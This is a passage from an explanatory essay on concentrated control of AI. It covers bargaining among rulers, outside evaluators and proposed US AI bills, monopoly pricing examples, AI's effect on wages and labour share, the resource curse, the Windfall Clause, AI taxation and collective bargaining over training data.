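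These arguments also affect the choice between American and Chinese leadership. If reflection doesn't lead people to the same values, a ruler's original values matter a great deal, which seems to support the view that the outcome depends on who dominates. But Moorhouse and MacAskill doubt that even the preferences all humans share are specific enough to lead them to the same view, and sharing a nationality is unlikely to bring their views much closer. An American who became absolute ruler might, after a thousand years of reflection, want something that most Americans would find worthless.

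### What several powers gain by bargaining

If people don't converge on the same values, they can still trade. Moorhouse and MacAskill imagine that most people want a comfortable society with familiar pleasures, while a small group wants to create as much happiness as physically possible. The majority could take the Milky Way and leave all the other reachable galaxies to the minority. Both groups would get nearly everything they wanted, even if the minority started with little power.

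Bargaining among rulers can lead to a good outcome only if at least one of them cares about the right things. Suppose 1 per cent of people would both discover the best moral view and act on it. A single ruler chosen at random would have a 1 per cent chance of being one of them. The chance of having at least one such person is about 10 per cent among ten rulers and 63 per cent among a hundred. Real rulers are not a random sample, and one member of a hundred might have too little influence to get a good deal. But with a single ruler, everything depends on that person's own views, and nobody else has anything to offer in exchange.

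Bargaining helps least when everyone wants as much as possible of the same thing. It also creates an opportunity for threats. A group that doesn't care about animals could threaten to torture them unless a group that does care hands over its resources. Suppose 2 per cent of all resources go into carrying out such threats and the rest are spent well. If each unit spent on threats does thirty times as much harm as a unit spent well does good, the harm cancels about 61 per cent of the good. A hegemon would have no rival to threaten it, which is an argument for concentrated power, although a cruel hegemon could do the same harm without any bargaining. Moorhouse and MacAskill take threats seriously but still consider trade among people with different values the most promising route to a future that achieves most of what it could.

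The best time to make such a bargain is before anyone has won. In *How to Make the Future Better*, MacAskill argues that the United States should prefer a guaranteed 80 per cent of a very large pie to an 80 per cent chance of all of it and a 20 per cent chance of nothing. The expected share is the same, but the last fifth adds little to a country that is already immensely rich. China could also benefit if it could trust the United States to keep the deal. Once the United States had won, it would no longer risk getting nothing, and only its leaders' principles, or institutions they couldn't overrule, would make it share.

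### What limits AI developers now?

Developers have set some limits for themselves. Anthropic trains its model Claude on a published constitution, and OpenAI has a similar document called the Model Spec. Lawfare describes such documents as both statements of a company's values and practical controls, because they influence a model's training data and the behaviour that training rewards. But they govern the model more than the company. *The Enlightened Absolutists*, an essay on AI companies and political economy, explains that constitutions traditionally work by dividing power to deter abuse. The Greek historian Polybius thought the Roman Republic was stable because the consuls, the senate and the popular assemblies could check one another. A company that writes, interprets and amends its own constitution has no equivalent checks on its power.

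Outside evaluators come closer to one. In October 2026, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that it had given six staff of METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, access similar to its employees'. Anthropic can require narrow redactions in their reports but can't veto the reports. In November, OpenAI announced in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* that it had made agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each group works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, though OpenAI can remove confidential information and ask for delays.

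Evaluators inside a company can see its unreleased systems, which matters because exclusive access to such systems is one of the three risk factors for a coup. Anthropic compares METR's staff to the examiners that regulators station in large banks, but those examiners work for an authority that can fine a bank or restrict its business. METR can only publish what it finds, and it needs the company's permission to stay.

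Evaluators also rely on employees being willing to talk to them. On 9 October, OpenAI announced it had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for what it called a "breach of trust". It said an investigation had found that they broke its policies on handling sensitive information. According to the Associated Press's *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*, the three dispute this and accuse OpenAI of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak said the company had objected to how he communicated with METR, and that talking to METR was his job. In a joint letter, the three said they feared the company's statements about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement about safety. OpenAI says the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

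Outsiders can't tell which account is right without seeing what the researchers shared and what the rules allowed. A company has legitimate reasons to protect its secrets, especially when a stolen model could help criminals or a hostile state. Whichever side is right, OpenAI wrote the rules, ran the process and imposed the penalty. An employee who wanted to warn an evaluator about something serious would have to consider that, much as an officer thinking of disobeying an order has to consider who will judge him.

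Congress could give outsiders legal powers. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* describes three major proposals, none of which was law on 4 December 2026. All three would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department, create a system of evaluations and let the government block dangerous models. They would not override stronger state laws.

| Proposal | What distinguishes it |
|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act (Representative Lori Trahan) | Sets no binding federal safety standards |
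| MONITOR Act (Senator Adam Schiff) | Requires approval before a company releases an advanced model |
| SAFE AI Act (discussion draft with one Republican backer) | Puts government evaluators inside companies, makes developers liable for harm their models do unintentionally to third parties, and lets the government require limits on how fast capabilities grow |

Requiring approval before release would do little about a company that kept its best model for its own use. The SAFE AI Act would deal better with exclusive access because evaluators inside the company could notice such a model. But most of the Act's measures would take 18 months to start, which is a long time when a leading developer may be only weeks ahead of the next.

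A regulator in the Commerce Department would also answer to the president. It could restrain a company that abused its power, but it would be a weak check on a president who wanted to use the company's AI against his opponents. The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon over surveillance and autonomous weapons involved the same problem. Blog of the APA (2026) argues that neither a government department nor a private company should be able to decide alone which safeguards apply. Anthropic acted rather like the Soviet commanders in 1991 by refusing what the state asked of it, though nobody had elected Anthropic either. Dividing the regulator's powers among Congress, the courts and an agency that the president can't easily control would let more people refuse such demands.

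Even well-designed institutions might struggle to supervise something much more intelligent than their members. In *Evaluating Bounded Superintelligent Authority in Multi-Level Governance*, Rost (2026) points out that theories of government have always assumed that rulers and ruled have comparable minds. Rost tests a hypothetical superintelligent authority with limited powers against six conditions for acceptable government, including accountability and non-domination, and finds structural failures on four. A court can review a decision only if its judges can understand the reasons for it. Legislators and judges would probably need their own AI advisers, from a developer other than the one they were supervising.

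## Who gets the benefits when control of AI is concentrated?

A dominant developer could comply with every court ruling and still keep most of the gains from AI. How well everyone else does depends on how large the benefits are, who can use AI and at what price, and who owns the income it generates. Access can be widespread even when ownership is not. Billions of people use search engines free of charge, for example, but far fewer own shares in the companies that run them.

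### What one firm, three firms or many would charge

Suppose AI services cost 20 a unit to supply, and demand is *P* = 100 − *Q*, where *P* is the price and *Q* is the number of units people buy. The most eager buyer would pay almost 100 for a unit, and others would pay less. If competition drives the price down to 20, people buy 80 units. Their surplus, which is what the services are worth to them minus what they pay, is ½ × 80 × 80 = 3,200.

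A monopolist's profit would be (80 − *Q*)*Q*, which is greatest when it sells 40 units at a price of 60. If three firms each chose how much to supply, given what the others supply, each would sell 20 units at a price of 40.

| | Price | Units sold | Users' surplus | Profits | Benefits lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full competition | 20 | 80 | 3,200 | 0 | 0 |
| Three firms | 40 | 60 | 1,800 | 1,200 | 200 |
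| One firm | 60 | 40 | 800 | 1,600 | 800 |

The last column shows the benefit that nobody receives because some people go without the services, even though they would pay more than the services cost to supply.

This example leaves out the cost of developing AI. According to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, though some of that must have gone on serving customers. If the price only covered the cost of supply, no developer could recover its research spending. Suppose each developer spends 300 on research. Three firms would produce a total benefit of 2,100 after research costs, and a monopolist would produce the same total because it pays for the research only once. If research cost more than 300 each, the monopolist would produce the larger total, but users would still get 1,800 from three firms and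 800 from one.

A monopolist might also use its profits to invent better AI. Its improvements would have to make every unit worth 40 more to users to leave them as well off as three firms would. Cutting the cost of supply wouldn't be enough, because even at zero cost the monopolist would charge 50 and leave users a surplus of only 1,250.

A monopolist could also charge different people different prices. If it knew exactly what each customer would pay, it could sell all 80 units, so no benefits would be lost, but it would keep the whole 3,200. AI companies already offer free, cheap and expensive versions of their products, and a system that talks to customers every day could learn a lot about what they would pay.

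A monopolist can also use its profits to buy political power. The monopolist earns 1,600 but would earn only 400 as one of three firms, so it would pay up to 1,200 for laws that kept two rivals out. Its customers would lose a total of 1,000, but if there are millions of them, hardly any would lose enough to make lobbying against such laws worthwhile.

### How fast are prices falling?

The current market looks more like the row with three firms than the one with a monopolist. *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Roodman and Bye, 2026) estimates that the cost of reaching a given test score falls about 13-fold a year. In January 2025, OpenAI's o3 model could score 75 per cent on an exam in PhD-level science for about 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later, GPT-5.6 Luna could do as well for 0.04 cents a question.

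The cost of an AI capability falls fastest when the capability is new, by 66 per cent a quarter, and slows to 32 per cent a quarter two years later. Roodman and Bye suggest that companies can briefly charge extra for a new capability until competition and better technology bring the price down. If they are right, a developer with no close rivals could charge extra for much longer.

Other evidence makes the fall in AI prices look less dramatic. *The Price of Progress* (2025) estimates a fall of 5- to 10-fold a year, but finds that running tests on the newest models has not become cheaper, because better models often use more computing power. A reader of Roodman and Bye's article adds that a business must pay for repeated attempts, checks and a person to approve the result, and those costs probably fall more slowly. Another reader notes that AI companies have been using investors' money to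 sell at a loss. A company that outlasted its rivals could raise its prices to end those losses.

Better chips and software would also reduce a monopolist's costs, so falling prices don't prove that competition is strong. But a monopolist would pass on less of the saving. In the pricing example, if the cost of supply fell from 20 to zero, the price would fall by 20 under full competition, by 15 with three firms and by 10 with one. With a differently shaped demand curve, a monopolist might pass on more.

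Open-weight models limit how long a developer can charge a high price for a given capability. Epoch AI's *Top 10 data insights and gradient updates of 2025* reports that the best open models that run on a consumer graphics card are a year or less behind the frontier. Tabarrok (2026) argues in *The Price of Intelligence is Falling Rapidly* that open models threaten the leading companies less than they seem to, because those companies' own models are also getting cheaper at every level of ability.

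These price trends cover only models that people can buy or download. The leading companies keep some of their strongest systems private, sometimes because criminals could misuse them. A developer with a much better model than anyone else's might also earn more by using it to design drugs or trade shares than by selling access. Prices for older capabilities could keep falling while the most valuable ones were not for sale.

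Even AI that everyone can afford may have very few owners. Suppose the price of a task falls from $1 to 8 cents, and people then buy thirty tasks for every one they bought before. Users get a much better deal, but they now spend $2.40 for every $1 they spent before, so the sellers' revenue more than doubles. Free models don't spread income evenly either, because only the owner of a data centre has enough chips to run a million copies of a model, even though anyone can download one to help write letters.

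### What happens to income when AI replaces labour?

Most people live mainly on wages, so who owns AI matters much more if AI can do their jobs. Korinek and Stiglitz (2017), in *Artificial Intelligence and Its Implications for Income Distribution and Unemployment*, describe two ways new technology increases inequality. Innovators earn more than their innovations cost them, especially when they have little competition, and the technology changes what other people's labour and property are worth.

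To study the second effect, they suppose that machines can replace workers perfectly. Output then depends on capital, such as factories, and on the total number of human and machine workers. Each new machine worker earns what it adds to output. It also makes labour less scarce, which lowers the pay of all existing workers and raises the return on capital by the same total amount.

Suppose output is the square root of capital times labour, and a country has 100 units of capital and 100 workers. Someone then adds 300 machine workers.

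| | Output | Human wages | Income of machine owners | Income of capital owners |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the machines | 100 | 50 | 0 | 50 |
| With 300 machine workers | 200 | 25 | 75 | 100 |
| After capital has also quadrupled | 400 | 50 | 150 | 200 |

Wages halve at first, then recover once there is enough capital for all the workers. By then the country is four times as rich, but people's wages have fallen from half of national income to an eighth. In the second row, the capital owners have gained 50 without doing anything, so a tax of half that gain would be enough to fully compensate the workers.

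Wages may not recover if something important, such as land, can't be reproduced. Data centres, factories and rich people's houses would compete for land, so rents would rise and workers could afford less. Korinek and Stiglitz conclude that the owners of these scarce resources would eventually receive the gains. But a tax on land doesn't reduce the amount of land, so a government could in principle use one to compensate everyone else without slowing growth. They also suggest shorter patents, which would pass innovators' gains on to consumers sooner. The American government once did something similar when it made AT&T license its patents free of charge.

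Korinek and Stiglitz reject the idea that compensating workers who lose their livelihoods to machines interferes with free markets. If people could have bought insurance before they knew whether they would become innovators or workers, they would have insured themselves against this loss. The winners would then have paid the losers under contracts they had all agreed to. Nobody sells this insurance, so redistribution has to replace it. Korinek and Stiglitz leave open whether the winners would allow this, and call the politics perhaps even more difficult than the economics.

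Restrepo (2025), in *We Won't be Missed*, is more optimistic about wages. In this model, AI can eventually do all the work that growth depends on, and people earn up to what it would cost in computing power to replace them. Average wages end up higher than before AGI. But labour's share of income can be no larger than

*H* / (*Q* + *H*),

where *H* is the computing power needed to do everyone's work and *Q* is the computing power that machines supply. If *Q* is equal to *H*, workers get at most half of all income. If it is 99 times as large, they get at most 1 per cent. Nothing stays permanently scarce in this model, which is the main reason wages don't fall.

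Both models mostly assume competitive markets. A monopolist's profits would come on top of the shift from labour to capital that they describe.

These are long-run results, but smaller changes in the same direction are already visible. *Resolving the automation paradox* (2026) reports that labour's share of American income fell from 67.8 per cent in 1987 to 58.4 per cent in 2019. It estimates that further automation would raise average wages, though wages in some sectors could fall. In *Automation and Aging in General Equilibrium* (2026), 10 per cent more AI capital raises output by 1.38 per cent but wages by only 0.35 per cent. In the model of *The Economic Benefits and Costs of AI* (2026), wages fall for workers AI can replace and rise for those whose work it complements. AI can't yet replace most workers outright. When Epoch AI tested six models on its own staff's work in November 2026,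 none met its standard for an employee.

### Would rulers share if they didn't need workers?

A falling labour share would do little harm if everyone owned an equal part of the machines, or if governments taxed the owners and shared out the money. But a selfish ruler like Olson's stationary bandit looks after workers only because he can tax what they produce. If he takes a third of all income, schooling that costs 100 and adds 400 to workers' output earns him 133 in tax, so he pays for it. If AI does most of the work and the same schooling adds only 60, he collects just 20 and would save money by closing the schools. He would have even less reason to share if he no longer needed human soldiers and officials.

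The nearest existing comparison is states that live on oil. Countries rich in oil or minerals tend to have slower growth or less accountable governments, which political scientists call the "resource curse". In 2025 Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine extended the idea to AI and called it the "intelligence curse".

Equatorial Guinea fits the theory well. Oil made it one of the richest countries in Africa per person, but most of its people stayed poor, and Teodoro Obiang has held power since seizing it in 1979. The political scientist Michael Ross found in 2001 that countries that depended on oil exports were less democratic than similar countries without oil. The economist Luis Martínez compared towns in Colombia and found that extra money from local taxes improved public services more than extra money from oil royalties did. Because the towns had the same national laws, this comparison avoids many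 of the problems of comparing whole countries.

Other researchers doubt that oil causes dictatorship. Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo followed countries over long periods, in some cases from 1800, and found that oil did not generally make them less democratic. Countries with weak governments may fail to develop other industries, which makes them look dependent on oil. Norway was a stable democracy before it found oil and is still one.

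Jørgen Juel Andersen and Ross replied that the harmful effect began only in the 1970s, when many governments took over oil production from foreign companies and could keep the profits. If so, the harm depends heavily on whether a ruler controls the income. Transferring AI from companies to a government could make things worse in a country where nobody can hold the government to account.

Some rulers share wealth even though they don't have to. Kuwait and Qatar collect little tax from their citizens, yet give them free health care, cheap housing and well-paid public jobs. But migrant workers, who make up most of Qatar's population, get few of these benefits. A hegemon might likewise be generous to a small group and ignore everyone else.

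AI could also create so much wealth that its owners could help everyone a great deal by giving away a small share. If world output grew a hundredfold and the owners gave away 1 per cent of it, that would equal everything the world produces now. Spread equally, it would end poverty, unless scarce land became too expensive. This is the best economic argument for not worrying too much about concentrated ownership. It depends on the owners being willing to give and staying willing, since nobody else could make them.

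### Countries without frontier developers

Most countries have no frontier AI developer. Segal counts forty notable models from the United States in 2024, fifteen from China and three from Europe. People elsewhere can still benefit as users, and low prices and open-weight models help them most. A clinic in Malawi can use a medical AI even if nobody in Malawi owns any part of it.

But these countries may lose income. Many poor countries have grown by selling cheap labour, first in textile factories and more recently in call centres. Suppose a country earns $1 billion a year from foreign companies' call centres, and AI can do the same work for $100 million. The foreign companies save $900 million, the AI developer receives the other $100 million, and the country loses up to $1 billion. *A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics* (2026) reports Korinek and Stiglitz's 2021 warning that AI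 could undo this route to development and widen the gap between countries. *The Windfall Clause* (O'Keefe, Cihon et al., 2020) adds that if people in rich countries lose their jobs first, they may buy less from poor countries.

A country can compensate people who lose out only if it can tax those who gain, and here the winners are abroad. It could tax the foreign developer's local sales, but Segal warns that large AI companies could cut a weaker state off from their models or computing power in a dispute over taxes. This threat is serious if the country has no other supplier to turn to, or if a single government could order all the suppliers to cut it off. A foreign company also can't easily take back an open-weight model that people have already downloaded. Poor countries therefore have an even stronger reason than rich ones to want more than one developer.

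Somewhat stronger countries have more options. India, Japan, South Korea and the Gulf states hope to become essential to one part of the supply chain, such as chips, energy or data centres. They also hope that using AI widely will matter as much as inventing it. Segal thinks they may never catch up if AI learns to improve itself, but a country that supplied something essential would still have bargaining power.

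### The Windfall Clause

O'Keefe and colleagues propose that AI companies make a binding promise, before anyone knows which of them will succeed, to give away part of any enormous profits. Their thresholds depend on a company's yearly profit as a share of world output. The last column shows their example of a company that earns $5 trillion in 2060, when they assume world output will be $268 trillion.

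| Profit as a share of world output | Part of the profit in this bracket that the company gives away | Gift in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 0.1% | 0 | 0 |
| 0.1% to 1% | 1% | $24 billion |
| 1% to 10% | 20% | $464 billion |
| Above 10% | 50% | 0 |

The total is about $488 billion, or just under 10 per cent of the profit. It would come to about $50 each for roughly 10 billion people. That could help the very poorest a great deal, but it wouldn't replace anyone's wages.

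The thresholds are very high. Apple's profit in 2018 was about 0.06 per cent of world output, and O'Keefe and colleagues found no company in history that had reached 1 per cent. The thresholds were set high partly because companies are more willing to sign a promise that will probably cost them nothing. Signing may also win goodwill and make governments less likely to seize the company's assets later. The promise becomes more expensive as a company comes closer to such profits, so it is best to ask early. The Collective Intelligence Project's essay *Predistribution over Redistribution* objects that the clause takes effect only after wealth has become extremely concentrated.

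Companies would also look for ways to avoid paying. O'Keefe and colleagues would count subsidiaries' profits and treat the money from selling an AI system to another company as profit. But a developer that used its AI to gain political power and earned little money from it would owe nothing.

A contract to share the benefits of AI is useful only if courts can enforce it. OpenAI once capped its first investors' returns at 100 times their investment, with the rest going to its non-profit parent. In 2025 it replaced this cap with ordinary shares. The attorneys general of California and Delaware had the power to object, and they negotiated conditions before allowing the change. The non-profit received about a quarter of the company. The attorneys general could influence the result because OpenAI was still subject to state law. A company too powerful for its government to control could ignore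 such officials, and a hegemonic state could tell its own courts not to enforce the contract.

### Taxes and public ownership

Governments can tax AI companies even if the companies have promised nothing. Korinek and Lockwood (2026), in *Public Finance in the Age of AI*, expect revenue from labour taxes to shrink as labour's share of income falls. They recommend that governments first rely more on consumption taxes, including taxes on the AI services that people buy for their own use. At this stage they would avoid taxing computing power or businesses' use of AI, because that would discourage useful investment.

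*Bad Taxes Would Slow AI Innovation* (2026), from the American think tank ITIF, opposes special taxes on AI use in general and doubts that revenue from labour taxes will collapse soon. In its model, labour's share of income would have to fall from 57 to 52 per cent in a single year before tax revenue dropped. The American share fell by only about 0.3 percentage points a year from 1987 to 2019, according to figures in *Resolving the automation paradox*. These figures are reassuring about the next few years, but not about a world in which AI can do nearly every job.

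In such a world, AI systems might use a growing share of resources for purposes other than human consumption, such as building more AI. A tax on what people buy would then miss much of the economy, so Korinek and Lockwood would tax AI capital directly. In their simplest model, the best yearly tax rate equals the rate at which people discount the future, or about 4 per cent. Capital that grew by 10 per cent a year before tax would still grow by 6 per cent after tax, and revenue would double every twelve years. More patient people would choose a lower rate to collect more later, unless they expected the owners of AI to become too powerful to tax. In that case, they would want more of the money now.

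A monopolist's excess profits are especially good to tax, because the tax needn't change what the company does. In the pricing example, a 62.5 per cent tax on the monopolist's profit of 1,600 would raise 1,000. Together with users' surplus of 800, that would give the public as much as users get from three untaxed firms. But the price would still be 60, and the 800 of surplus lost to monopoly pricing would not be recovered.

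Governments could also own shares in AI companies. Norway's oil fund invests the country's oil income for present and future generations. Korinek and Lockwood suggest that similar funds buy into AI early, as insurance in case most income ends up going to AI's owners. Korinek and Stiglitz suggest giving shares to workers, and Bostrom's open investment model would let foreigners buy shares too. But a government that receives a large part of a monopolist's profits, whether through shares or taxes, may not want to let competitors in.

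Alaska reduces politicians' control over its oil money by paying a yearly dividend from its fund directly to residents. If Andersen and Ross are right about who controls the income, this is safer than leaving all the money to the government. Residents can vote out politicians who cut the dividend, but it is not guaranteed. In 2016 the governor vetoed about half of the money for it, and the following year the state's Supreme Court ruled that residents had no automatic right to the full amount.

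If a company is the hegemon, taxes and shares both depend on a government strong enough to collect the money. Citizens of a hegemonic state depend on elections and courts for protection, and foreigners have almost none. O'Keefe and colleagues point out that taxes mainly benefit citizens of the country that collects them. Foreign shareholders are in a slightly better position, because a state that seized their shares would find it harder to attract investors later, though that wouldn't deter a hegemon that no longer needed investors.

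### Bargaining over data

People who can't tax a developer or vote against it may still produce the data it needs. AI companies train their models on the work of writers, researchers, artists and ordinary users, mostly without paying them. Vincent, Prewitt and Li (2025), in *Collective Bargaining in the Information Economy Can Address AI-Driven Power Concentration*, explain that information is cheap to copy, so competition drives its price towards zero and most of its value goes to whoever can collect and use it on the largest scale. They propose that people who produce information join organisations that negotiate for them, as trade unions do for workers.

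Suppose a model is worth 1,000 if its developer can train it on a thousand news archives and 700 without any of them. The archives overlap so much that losing any one makes almost no difference, so each publisher alone can demand almost nothing. Together, the publishers could demand up to 300. They could also ask for limits on how the developer uses their work, which a tax would not give them.

Competitors who agree on a price may be breaking competition law, so Vincent and colleagues want governments to make exceptions for these organisations. They doubt that regulation alone will work because AI companies have so much political influence. That influence could also block the exceptions. They also think open models won't be enough if the best closed models stay ahead or if only people with capital can profit from open ones.

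This kind of bargaining needs less government help than taxes do, because producers can refuse to supply new work. But a developer can keep using what it has already collected, and could probably do without new human work if its AI learned mainly from its own experiments. It might also find a group of producers who accepted worse terms. A hegemonic state could order people to hand over their data. Producers therefore have the most bargaining power while several developers still compete for their work.
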